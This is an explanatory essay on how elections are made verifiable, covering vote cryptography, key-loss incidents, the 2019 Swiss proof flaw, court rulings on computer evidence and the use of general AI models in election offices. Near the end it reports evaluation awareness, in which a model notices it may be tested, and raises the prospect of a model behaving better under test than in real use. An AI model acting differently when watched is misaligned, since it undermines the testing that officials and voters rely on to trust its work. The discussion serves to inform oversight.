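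To decrypt it, the organisers raise 12 to the power 7, which gives 16. They then look for the number that gives 18 when multiplied by 16. That number is 4, since 16 × 4 is 64, which becomes 18. Because 4 is 2 × 2, the organisers know there were two yes votes without having opened an individual ballot.

Real systems that use this method, called ElGamal encryption, work with numbers hundreds of digits long, for which no published method can find the secret key in a useful time on an ordinary computer. With 23, anybody can find it by trying powers of 2 until one gives 13. Cryptographers call the task of finding the right power the discrete logarithm problem.

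### Proving the total

Ada's device could cheat by encrypting 50 instead of 1, so each entry needs a proof that it contains a 0 or a 1. The organisers could also announce a false total. They have to prove that they got 16 by raising 12 to the same secret power that turns 2 into 13, without revealing the power:

1. They pick a new random number, say 4, and publish 2⁴ and 12⁴, which become 16 and 13.
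2. A public formula turns all the published numbers into a challenge, say 3.
3. They publish 4 + 3 × 7 = 25.
4. Anyone can check that 2²⁵ equals 16 × 13³ (both become 8) and that 12²⁵ equals 13 × 16³ (both become 3).

The random 4 hides the key inside the 25. If the organisers had announced a false total, at most one possible challenge would let them pass, and they do not choose the challenge. With numbers this small, they would have one chance in eleven of passing. With the much larger numbers used in a real election, the chance is negligible.

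### What the voter checks and what anyone can check

*End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) divides verification into three checks. The voter checks that the device encrypted the right choice and that the encrypted vote is on the public list. Anyone can check that the announced total matches the list.

The first of these is difficult, because Ada cannot do the arithmetic in her head and her device might have encrypted a no. One solution is to let her make as many encrypted ballots as she likes and cast only one. The device must reveal the random numbers it used for the others, so that a different computer can repeat the encryption and check the result. The device cannot predict which ballot she will cast, so it cannot falsify only that one. If it falsifies 0.5% of ballots and voters test 2,000 of them at random, the chance that no test finds a false one is about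 1 in 20,000.

The Swiss online system instead mails voters a paper sheet with a secret code for each possible answer. After they vote, the website shows the code for the answer it received. A phone that had altered the vote could not show the code for the voter's real choice, because it does not have the codes. This works only if the printer has kept the codes secret and the voter checks the displayed code against the sheet.

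Voters can easily find their entries on the public list, but enough of them have to look to catch missing ballots. If a server drops 200 ballots and 1% of voters check, there is a 13% chance that nobody notices. If 5% check, the chance falls below 0.01%.

Checking the total takes a program, and Benaloh and colleagues insist that people must be free to choose or write their own. They do not count an election as end-to-end verifiable if only a privileged few can verify it. The Swiss trials fall short of that standard because the electoral board verifies on everyone else's behalf. Even with a free choice of program, most citizens would be trusting a programmer, which is hard to reconcile with the German Constitutional Court's 2009 ruling that citizens must be able to check a count without expert knowledge.

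A voter who finds an error also has to convince others that it is real. If Ada says she pressed yes and her device encrypted no, an observer has no evidence beyond her word. Forged receipts could also make an honest election look fraudulent. Benaloh and colleagues describe Scantegrity II, a system used in local elections in Takoma Park, Maryland, that gave voters a short code only after they marked a choice. Anyone who falsely claimed that a vote had gone missing would have to guess that code.

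### What neither check covers

A phone infected with malware can send Ada's choice to somebody else before encrypting it. Her entry on the list is still correct, so no check reveals the leak.

Neither check stops a husband or employer from watching someone vote at home and telling them how to vote. Estonia, which has offered online voting since 2005, lets people vote again and counts only the last vote, but this doesn't help someone whose coercer stays with them until voting closes.

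The mathematical tests also assume that the list of voters is correct, so an ineligible voter's encrypted ballot passes them all. If the list shows names, people who didn't vote can check whether someone cast a ballot in their name, but few would think to do so, and people who have died can't. A ballot that nobody will ever be able to decrypt also passes every test.

### Splitting the key

Anyone who holds the whole key in the example can decrypt Ada's ballot as easily as the total, so election organisers often divide the key among several *trustees*, who each hold one part.

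The standard way to split a key among trustees is a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the secret key is 7, the organisers can use a straight line that has height 7 at position zero and rises by 3 at each step. Its heights at positions one, two and three are 10, 13 and 16, and each of three trustees gets one of these numbers. Any two trustees can draw the line and read off its height at zero. One trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at zero. Real systems use remainders here too, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. To require three trustees instead of two, the organisers use a curve that takes three points to determine.

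The trustees can decrypt the total without ever reassembling the key. Each one applies their share of the key to the encrypted total and publishes the result with a proof like the one above, and anyone can combine the results. The trustees can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever knows the whole key.

If any *k* of *n* trustees can decrypt the result, *k* of them can also secretly read individual ballots, and the result is lost if more than *n* − *k* lose their key shares. Raising *k* makes the votes more private but the result easier to lose. Suppose, for example, that each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a share and a 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

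| Trustees needed | Chance of losing the result | Chance that enough are corrupt to read ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Requiring all three trustees makes losing the result almost three times as likely as with a single keyholder. Adding trustees while requiring only a majority reduces both this risk and the risk of exposing votes, provided the failures are independent.

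### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, an end-to-end verifiable online voting system. In its 2025 election, three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and all three shares were needed to decrypt the result. When voting ended in November, one trustee had irretrievably lost their share. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said the result was technically impossible to obtain.

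The association held the vote again, from 21 November to 20 December, and the trustee stepped down. It also switched to a rule under which any two of three trustees can decrypt. By the figures in the table, this makes losing the result about fifty times less likely, but two corrupt trustees can now read ballots.

Every encrypted ballot in the first election was intact, and members could check that theirs was on the list. Repeating a national referendum would take much more money and effort than asking an association's members to vote again.

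### Basel's three USB sticks

The Swiss system splits its key between two groups, and both must take part to decrypt the votes. Chancellerie d'État de Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a review by five other cantons that use or planned to use online voting, describes the routine they follow. Before the vote, staff use a computer with no internet connection to generate two random 50-character passwords, one for the officials who run the system and one for the electoral board. Together the passwords rebuild the private key. Each group stores its password on three encrypted USB sticks that open with a PIN. Staff also decrypt a test ballot box to check that the system works.

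In Basel-Stadt, the officials' password became inaccessible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The canton warns the e-voting crisis group that it may have lost access to the password |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. | It tells the public that it probably cannot count the online votes, about 1,800 at that point |
| 7 March | It announces that every attempt has failed; the box now holds 2,048 votes |
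| 8 March | Officials publish the results without those votes |
| 10 March | The canton announces an external investigation and acknowledges that prosecutors have opened a criminal case |
| 17 March | The cantonal government accepts a voter's complaint that it violated her political rights |

About 250 people therefore voted online after the canton had said it probably could not count their votes. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), a member of the cantonal parliament asked why officials had not blocked the site or put a warning on it. He also asked whether they had contacted the 30 eligible voters with disabilities who lived in the canton and could still have voted in person. Most of the roughly 10,300 other eligible voters lived abroad and could not vote in person.

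The cause is still unclear. A government spokesperson told Swissinfo that staff had tried three sticks with the correct code and none worked. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a blog analysis, found the official statements consistent with the system's published code. It concluded that either three separate devices had failed in an extraordinary coincidence or somebody had sabotaged them.

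A shared mistake is a third possibility. The sticks in the cantons' review permanently erase their contents after ten wrong PINs, so a correct code would be useless if someone had already caused all three to erase. Nothing published shows that this happened. The canton first said there was no sign of outside manipulation, but Swissinfo reported that police specialists then found the indications that prompted the prosecutors' inquiry. Those indications justify an investigation but do not establish that anyone committed fraud.

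In June the other cantons were still waiting for the external investigation's findings. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus*, published on 30 November 2026, gave no cause for the failure beyond a technical fault. It also reported that Basel's trials remained suspended and that the Federal Supreme Court had refused to hear a further complaint from the voter. She wanted the government to address whether the chancellery had breached its duty of care. The court held that the government had already given her what she asked for by recognising the violation.

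The other cantons went on voting online. In April the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which licenses each use of the system, called a repeat of the Basel failure very unlikely (*Media releases*). The cantons have replaced older sticks, tightened their checklists and begun to keep an extra copy of the officials' password on the offline computer. But the electoral board's password still exists only on three sticks of the same sort. If all three failed, the votes would be unreadable, as Basel's were.

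The usual rule for backups is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. Basel had three copies, all on the same kind of storage. The cantons are still studying whether to adopt the full rule. They have reason to be careful, because each extra copy of a password is another that could be stolen.

### A proof that accepted altered votes

In February 2019 Swiss Post invited hackers to attack a new version of its e-voting system, which the Spanish company Scytl had developed. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the source code instead. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), they showed that an insider could have altered votes while the system's proof of correct counting still passed verification.

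The Swiss system mixes encrypted votes instead of adding them, so it can also handle ballots too complicated to add. A server re-encrypts every ballot by multiplying it by a fresh encryption of zero. Ada's entry (8, 1), multiplied by (16, 18), becomes (13, 18), which is still a yes. The server then shuffles the ballots and passes them to the next server, which does the same. After the last server has finished, officials can decrypt each ballot separately without knowing whose it is.

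A dishonest server could replace some of the ballots while it shuffles them, so each server must prove that it only disguised and reordered them. As part of the proof, the server commits to certain numbers before it sees a challenge. To commit to 3, it might pick a random number, 2, and publish 2³ × 13², which reduces to 18 in modular arithmetic. Publishing 18 is like handing over a sealed envelope, since it reveals nothing about the 3.

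The seal works only if the server doesn't know which power of 2 gives 13. If it knows the power is 7, it can open the same 18 as a commitment to 5, because 2⁵ × 13⁸ also becomes 18. It can then wait for the challenge and claim whichever number makes the proof pass.

In the Swiss system each server generated its own equivalents of the 13 at random, and nothing showed that it had thrown away the powers behind them. Lewis and her colleagues built false proofs that the verification procedure accepted. They saw no sign that anyone had planted the weakness. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from insiders, but the proof was meant to protect voters against insiders.

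The simple repair was to derive those numbers from a public formula, so that nobody can know the powers. Within weeks, the researchers found another flaw: the formula that produced the challenge in the decryption proof left out some values it should have covered, so a cheat could choose those values afterwards and turn valid votes into nonsense. A related weakness affected the older version that four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version from the vote of 19 May.

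In June 2019 the Swiss government dropped its plan to make online voting a regular channel. It later redesigned the trials around published code, stricter security rules and review by independent experts. The new rules took effect in July 2022. Three cantons received licences in March 2023, and the first vote under them took place that June, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery.

Bern University of Applied Sciences (2026) examined four releases of the software received between June and December 2025. Hackers reported six weaknesses in the 2026 public test, none of them critical, and Swiss Post paid them 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). One issue was rated high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Such tests are good at finding faulty code, but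 they would not have found a problem with Basel's sticks.

Swiss Post also plans to hand part of the operation to the telecoms company Swisscom from 2028, as Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reported. If the two companies run different mixing servers, an insider at one of them would find it harder to trace ballots.

### Which guarantees rest on hard problems

A fast way to solve the discrete logarithm problem would break some of the guarantees of an election built on ElGamal encryption, but not all of them.

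| Guarantee | What it depends on | If discrete logarithms became easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read a posted ballot | Discrete logarithms | Lost, for past elections too |
| The total matches the posted ballots, when officials add them | The formula that sets the challenge | Kept |
| The servers did not alter votes while mixing | Discrete logarithms and that formula | Lost for new elections |
| Too few trustees cannot work out the key from their shares | No hard problem | Kept, but anyone could get the key from the public key |

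As the second row shows, the proof of a correct total doesn't rely on keeping the key secret. An organiser who announced a false total could still answer at most one of the possible challenges, even with unlimited computing power to search for the key. If the key were public, anyone could open every ballot and add up the votes, which would make the total easier to check but end the secret ballot.

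The mixing proof is different because it uses the sealed commitments. Everyone would be able to open a commitment as any number they chose, as the insider could in 2019.

To forge a proof, a cheat needs a way to break the cryptography while the election is going on, so a method discovered in 2040 would not falsify a total from 2026. It could still reveal how people voted, because anyone may have kept a copy of the public list of encrypted votes. If the list shows names, an employer or a new government could read off each person's vote. Officials could not undo that, though they can correct a wrong total by counting again.

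Some designs therefore publish commitments instead of encrypted votes, because these commitments hide their contents from any amount of computing power. However, the proof of the total then depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. A system with a public list can generally make either its secrecy or its proof unconditional, but not both.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

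On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithm and withholds the methods. The companies describe no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both have nevertheless moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

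The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that RSA-2048, a common standard, had not been broken. But RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and ElGamal encryption does not, so this is little evidence that ElGamal is safe.

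Nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed can yet say whether any voting system is affected. If the weakness concerns discrete logarithms of the kind that voting systems use, the secrecy of ballots already posted is at risk, and so are future mixing proofs. If it concerns digital signatures, an attacker might be able to cast ballots in other people's names, although the encrypted votes would stay private.

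An affected system could not simply adopt the new US standards, because they cover agreeing on keys and signing messages. A voting system needs encryption that lets officials add or mix votes and prove that they did it correctly. Researchers have built such systems on newer mathematics, but these have had far less testing than the Swiss one. The next Swiss vote with online ballots is due on 28 February 2027, so the Federal Chancellery may have to decide whether to allow online voting before anyone has published the details.

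## Courts, computer evidence and the citizen's ability to check

A voter who doubts a certified result needs a court that will hear the complaint, evidence, and a remedy that the court can order. Courts in different countries have disagreed about all three. Much depends on whether the election office or the voter has the burden of proof.

### Germany's test for voting machines

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored each vote only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Two voters objected to the result, although neither could identify a machine that had miscounted.

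In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the use of the electronic voting machines at issue had been unconstitutional. It reasoned that elections in a democratic republic are public business, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Voters must be able to see that the machine has recorded their vote truthfully, at least as a basis for a later recount, and citizens must be able to check how officials arrived at the result. A printed total is not enough because it shows only that the machine processed as many votes as there were voters.

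The judges worried that one faulty or altered program could affect every machine that runs it, whereas rigging many paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

The government relied on a federal institute's tests of sample machines, the interior ministry's approval and seals applied by officials. The court held that these safeguards could not replace the citizen's own check, because the tests take place long before the vote and only specialists can evaluate them. Even publishing the source code would add little. The wish for a quick result did not justify the machines either, since the constitution does not require a result on election night.

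The court did accept machines that print a paper record for the voter to inspect, and scanners that read hand-marked ballots. It left open whether other technology could meet the test.

The court refused to order a new election. It found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned, so it considered any effect on the seats marginal at most, and not enough to outweigh the interest in keeping an elected parliament in place. This reasoning is a little circular, because machines that keep no independent record are unlikely to show signs of a miscount.

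### India's uncounted paper slips

Indian voting machines also count electronically, but a printer beside them shows the voter a slip with the chosen candidate's name and symbol. The slip stays behind a window for seven seconds and then drops into a box. Officials count the slips from five randomly chosen polling stations in each state assembly constituency and compare them with the machines' totals. In 2024 the Association for Democratic Reforms, a civic group, asked the Supreme Court to order a count of every slip or a return to paper ballots.

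In *Association for Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India and another*, Justice Khanna (2024) accepted that voters have a fundamental right to have their votes accurately recorded and counted, but held that this does not give them a right to any particular safeguard, such as a full count of the paper slips. Officials had compared more than 40 million slips with the electronic totals and found one mismatch, at a polling station where the presiding officer had forgotten to delete the practice votes. A full count would delay results, require more staff, and create opportunities for human error and mischief. The slips are soft, sticky thermal paper, and a team of three takes about five hours to count a batch.

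Justice Datta agreed, and added that suspicion alone is not enough to bring such a case. The petitioners had cited a European country, presumably Germany, that gave up electronic voting after a court ruling. Datta replied that India's size makes its elections very different and that nobody had shown the two countries' machines to be alike.

The difference between the Indian and German machines helps India, because the Indian slip is close to the printed record that the German court described as acceptable. The Indian dispute was about how much of the paper officials must count, which the German judges did not have to decide.

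The Indian judgment is weaker on that question than it looks. Datta described the check as covering 5% of the slips, but in 2019 officials checked 20,687 machines from about 1,035,000 polling stations, or 2%. That sample was large enough to detect a national fault, since it would have included about 200 faulty machines if 1% of all machines had been wrong. The check is much less useful in a single constituency. If somebody had altered 25 of its 250 machines, a random check of five would miss all of them about 59% of the time.

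Candidates can ask the local returning officer to count more slips, though the officer can refuse a request as frivolous. Since 2017, officers have agreed in 100 cases, and the counts matched in all of them. A voter can challenge the result within 45 days but would need proof, and the best proof may be the slips that nobody has counted.

The court did add two safeguards. Officials must now seal the devices that load candidates' symbols into the printers and keep them for at least 45 days. A candidate who finishes second or third may pay for an inspection of the chips in 5% of a constituency's machines, with a refund if it finds tampering. The inspectors are engineers from the companies that made the machines, so candidates must rely on experts, and the German court considered expert checks no substitute for citizens' own.

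### Kenya annuls a presidential election

In Kenya's presidential election of 8 August 2017, officials counted paper ballots by hand at each of 40,883 polling stations and wrote the totals on a form. The law required them to send a scan of this form to the national tallying centre, so that anyone could compare it with the final result. Three days after the vote, the electoral commission announced that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 44% (Mutuma, 2021, *Kenya's annulled presidential election*).

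The chairman had based this announcement only on summary forms from the 290 constituencies. On 15 August the commission admitted that it still lacked authentic forms from 5,015 polling stations, representing up to 3.5 million votes, more than twice Kenyatta's lead of about 1.4 million.

Odinga alleged that somebody had hacked the results system. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to give the parties read-only access to its servers, supervised by two court-appointed experts. The commission instead supplied logs already copied onto a hard disk and refused to say where they came from. Late the next day it allowed live access, but not to the logs. It also withheld its firewall settings, saying disclosure would make the system vulnerable, but the experts disagreed.

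In the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017*, the majority reasoned that the electoral commission had to prove it had followed the law because it held the records. Because the commission had disobeyed the court's order to disclose them, the court would assume the worst about what it had withheld. The majority accepted that either outsiders had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and could not verify the results, but it did not decide which.

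Kenya's Supreme Court held in 2017 that an election which was "neither transparent nor verifiable" was invalid regardless of how many votes Uhuru Kenyatta had received. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had found a similar defect in the 2005 parliamentary election but left parliament in place.

In *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, the majority had no evidence of anything wrong with the voting or the hand counts. One dissenting judge, Ndungu (2017), objected that failures outside the voters' control should not override their choice. The paper ballots still existed, so a recount could in principle have shown who won. But the constitution gave the court only 14 days to rule, too little time to recount some 15 million ballots.

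According to Kenya Law, the court ordered a new election within 60 days. Odinga boycotted it, saying that the commission had not reformed, and Kenyatta won about 98% of the vote on a turnout below 40%. Two sets of petitioners challenged this result in *Harun Mwau vs IEBC and 3 others* (2017), and the Supreme Court of Kenya ruled against them. The annulment enforced the rules, but because of the boycott voters did not get a second real contest between the two men.

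### New South Wales voids three council elections

Courts can order a new election with more confidence when they know how many people lost their votes. On 4 December 2021, the Australian state of New South Wales let voters use its internet voting system, iVote, in council elections for the first time. The system handled 671,657 ballots, over 100,000 more than officials had planned for. Under this load, it failed to send some registered users their voting credentials before voting closed.

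The New South Wales electoral commission knew which voters had missed out on voting and modelled how often their votes could have changed who won a seat. Miragliotta and Murray (2022) report its estimates in *iVote, the 2021 NSW Government Elections and the Future of Internet Voting*.

| Contest | Voters shut out | Estimated chance of a different result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempsey | 34 | 61% | Void |
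| Singleton | 55 | 43% | Void |
| Shellharbour Ward A | 54 | 7% | Void |
| Hay, Kiama and Rosehill ward | not reported | 1% | Results stood |

The electoral commissioner asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on the first three. The judge found that the missing votes had a real potential to change at least one seat in each. He voided all the seats in each contest because councillors are elected by proportional representation. Under that system, surplus votes pass from one candidate to the next, so a few extra ballots can change the order in which several people win.

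He rejected arguments about cost and public confidence, holding that the priority was to give voters a properly elected council. The 22 councillors in the case had done nothing wrong, but those who wanted to stay had to campaign again. The NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on the conduct of the Kempsey Shire Council election* (2023) records that Kempsey voted again on 30 July 2022.

In Shellharbour, the rerun had an estimated 93% chance of being unnecessary. When the commissioner chose which contests to take to court, he in effect set the threshold between a 1% and a 7% chance that a rerun was needed. Vanessa Teague, one of the researchers who had broken the Swiss voting proof, called the modelling highly conservative, so the threshold may have left out contests that deserved a closer look.

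### England presumes that computers work

Because the commission in the Kenyan case held the records, it had to prove that it had followed the law. English criminal courts instead presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament scrap this requirement because it thought most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by incorrect data. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and courts have since relied on an older common-law presumption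 that machines are in working order. The voting failures described earlier cast doubt on the Law Commission's reasoning, since the errors people find are the obvious ones.

The hardest test of the presumption came in the prosecutions of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up. It prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

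In court, the Horizon figures were evidence that money was missing. A sub-postmaster could challenge them because the presumption that a computer was working correctly is rebuttable, as *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) notes. But the evidence needed to do this was in error records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was at fault and repeatedly asked for more of its data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

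*UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) reports more than 700 prosecutions linked to Horizon's failures. Including cases brought by other prosecutors, courts convicted more than 900 people. In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Individual appeals were so slow that Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

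The presumption that computers work correctly was only part of the cause of the wrongful Horizon convictions. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 rulings on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew. A stricter rule on computer evidence would have helped only if prosecutors had obeyed it honestly. But it would have required the Post Office to show that Horizon was reliable, and the sub-postmasters could not have tested this themselves.

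Between January and April 2025, the government consulted on changing the presumption, largely because of the Horizon cases (SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025)). The Ministry of Justice still lists the consultation as closed without an outcome, and the government that launched it has since left office, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that restoring section 69 alone would not be enough. They call both the old section and the presumption outdated because police now use software whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work exactly as designed and still pick out the wrong person at a known rate. A court therefore needs to know how often the program is wrong in cases like the one before it, which evidence that it was operating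 correctly does not show.

### Why American officials must certify

In the United States, the official who certifies a count usually has no right to refuse. Courts have long treated a county board's work as ministerial, meaning that the board must add up the returns and sign the total by a deadline. If the board refuses, a court can order it to certify.

Julie Adams, a Republican member of the election board in Fulton County, Georgia, declined to certify primary results in 2024, saying she had not received the records she needed to check them. She asked a court to rule that certification was discretionary. In October 2024 Judge Robert McBurney ruled that Georgia's boards must certify. Boards that see signs of fraud or error can investigate and report them to the district attorney, but they cannot withhold the result. The State Election Board had adopted a rule allowing a "reasonable inquiry"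 before certification. The Georgia Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2025 because the board had exceeded its authority.

The case for this rule is strong. County board members are often party appointees, have only a few days, and cannot hold a trial. If one of them could refuse to certify on suspicion, a single county could hold up a statewide result. In 2022, commissioners in Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and two of the three complied. The third still voted no and said he based his vote on gut feeling, not evidence.

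The public can learn little from a certificate about whether the count was right. A board may correct an adding mistake before it signs, but it must sign even if it has doubts it cannot resolve in time. Audits and courts must then make any later corrections. In Georgia, a losing candidate or a voter generally has five days after certification to contest the result. In the ten states that audit only after certifying, the evidence for such a challenge may arrive too late.

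American courts will review a signed vote total if someone brings them evidence, whereas under the enrolled bill rule they refuse to examine how a signed statute was passed. Statutes also give some state officials wider powers, which allowed North Carolina's State Board to order a new election in the Ninth District.

### Does the German test rule out statistics and cryptography?

A risk-limiting audit uses statistics only to determine how many ballots officials examine before they stop. This may look doubtful if citizens must be able to check a count without expert knowledge, but anybody can read the sampled ballots.

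The German court accepted electronic counting as long as people can use a paper record to check the result, and did not say that officials must always recount all of the paper. On this reading, a statistical audit is acceptable if someone who distrusts the sample can get a full hand count, but it would be much harder to defend if the law made the sample's result final. India's arrangement is open to the same objection, since a returning officer can refuse to count more slips.

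A cryptographic proof may not be backed by a readable ballot. The German judges gave little weight to published source code because only specialists can evaluate it, and the same objection applies to a published proof. Swiss return codes come closer to meeting that objection because voters need no expertise to compare a code on a screen with one on paper, but the codes cover only the recording of the vote.

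Paper voters also rely on strangers, as defenders of these systems can point out. Datta made a similar point about India's old paper ballots, which officials took away and counted out of the voter's sight. No German can watch every polling station, but any citizen can go to one and understand what happens there, and a fraud large enough to matter would have to get past many such people. Voters need a program to check an encrypted count, and if everyone relies on the same few programs, one mistake can mislead them all.

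The test therefore probably rules out an election in which cryptography provides the only evidence, although it allows cryptographic checks alongside paper. The court left open whether other technology could make a count verifiable. It also said that limited exceptions can serve other constitutional principles, as postal voting does by letting more people take part. A government could use that argument to justify online voting for citizens abroad whose postal ballots would arrive too late. It would be a weak argument for moving everyone else online, because they can already vote on paper.

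## What changes when the certifier is a general AI model

The scanners and matching programs in the cases so far each did one job that their makers had fixed. A *general AI model*, such as a large language model, does many jobs from instructions in ordinary language. The same model could read a tally sheet and draft the minutes of the board that certifies the count. A model working as an agent can also take actions, such as submitting a form or changing a record.

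### What election offices use AI for

Electoral authorities have long used AI-driven tools to detect patterns, read ballots and check biometrics, according to *From Promise to Practice* (2026), a report by the United Nations Development Programme. Most of these tools are narrow, like the face recognition in Nigeria's BVAS devices.

Election offices have started using general models for less sensitive work. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) describes five uses in American offices, none of which decides whether a vote counts: social media posts, poll worker schedules, turnout forecasts, training materials and meeting minutes. The Commission advises offices not to start with legal determinations or mission-critical processes. It also advises them never to enter individual voter registration information, which rules out asking a general model to find doubtful registrations.

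Drafting minutes is the use of AI that comes closest to certification. Staff recorded meetings and had AI transcribe them and list the motions. One transcript contained inappropriate words that nobody had spoken. The software also got election terms wrong and sometimes confused speakers with similar voices. People who attended would probably notice an invented sentence but could easily miss a swapped name, which matters because the minutes may be the only record of who voted for what. Staff checked the motions before using them, but repeating that check later requires the recording.

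In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, Lia Merivaki of Georgetown University warns against replacing existing voter-list procedures with AI models, because data entry errors are very common and eligible voters would suffer as a result. Automated signature comparison has gone further, as in North Carolina's trial, but with specialised software. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* found that electoral bodies still use AI mostly for low-risk tasks, though more of them are exploring advanced uses.

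### How well models read paper

No published study seems to give an error rate for general AI models on ballots or tally sheets. The closest evidence comes from older software and from other tasks.

In four small experiments, *iOCR* (2022) tested a text-recognition program that reads votes from printed ballots. The program was either fully accurate or more accurate than standard software, but nobody had tried it in a real election.

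Handwriting is harder to read. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) reports an error rate of 0.89% for single handwritten digits on Australian ballots, about five times the best result on a standard collection of tidy digits. Australian Senate voters must number at least six boxes in one part of the ballot or at least twelve in the other. If the errors are independent, about 5% of ballots with six numbers contain a misread digit, and about 10% of those with twelve. Because a misread digit can invalidate a ballot, voters who number more boxes are more likely to lose their votes, and a party that many of them support loses votes too. Having people check the readings should reduce these errors.

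*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could report which way the symbols on eye-test charts pointed. In their faster mode, GPT got 97% right and Gemini 43%. When the models spent longer reasoning, Grok came first with 96.6%. Each model's errors tended toward one direction, such as "right" for Gemini and "down" for Claude in some tests. A ballot reader with a similar bias might default to the top box. Its errors would then all help one candidate, as Antrim's outdated file did, instead of cancelling out.

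Gemini gave the same answer 96% of the time when it reread a chart, although most of its answers were wrong. Running a ballot through the same model twice is therefore a poor check. Newer models may do much better on these charts, and ballots are easier to read in some ways because the box to mark is beside a printed name.

### No complete specification

A ballot scanner's rule for a vote can fit in a sentence, such as "count the oval if the mark darkens more than a set share of it". Testers can make marks just above and just below the limit and check the results. Nobody can write down such a rule for a general AI model, because its behaviour comes from training on a vast number of examples. Testers can only try cases and count the mistakes.

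If a model reads *n* randomly chosen marks without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. The 2005 US guidelines allowed one error in 500,000 ballot positions, so a model would have to read about 1.5 million positions without a mistake to show that it meets that limit. A computer can do that quickly, but the result covers only ballots like those in the test, and the next election may bring a new layout or an unfamiliar script. Fixed software also fails on inputs its makers did not expect. Westchester's scanners refused the ballots when this happened, whereas a general model is more likely to return a plausible answer.

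Testers also assume that a system will behave the same way in use as it did in testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a test the institute ran, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested could pass an approval test and then do worse on election day.

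A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

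Election tests are easy to recognise because officials typically mark a small stack of ballots neatly and give each candidate a different total, such as one, two and three. A scanner cannot use these clues to behave differently during a test, but a system that recognises tests can. In the 2010s, Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

### Behaviour that depends on wording

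A general model's instructions can affect its results, just as its settings can. In the eye-chart test, explaining how to decode the symbols helped Grok but made Claude and Gemini less accurate. An office that asks "Do these signatures match?" may get more acceptances than one that asks "Is there any reason to doubt this signature?", even if both use the same model.

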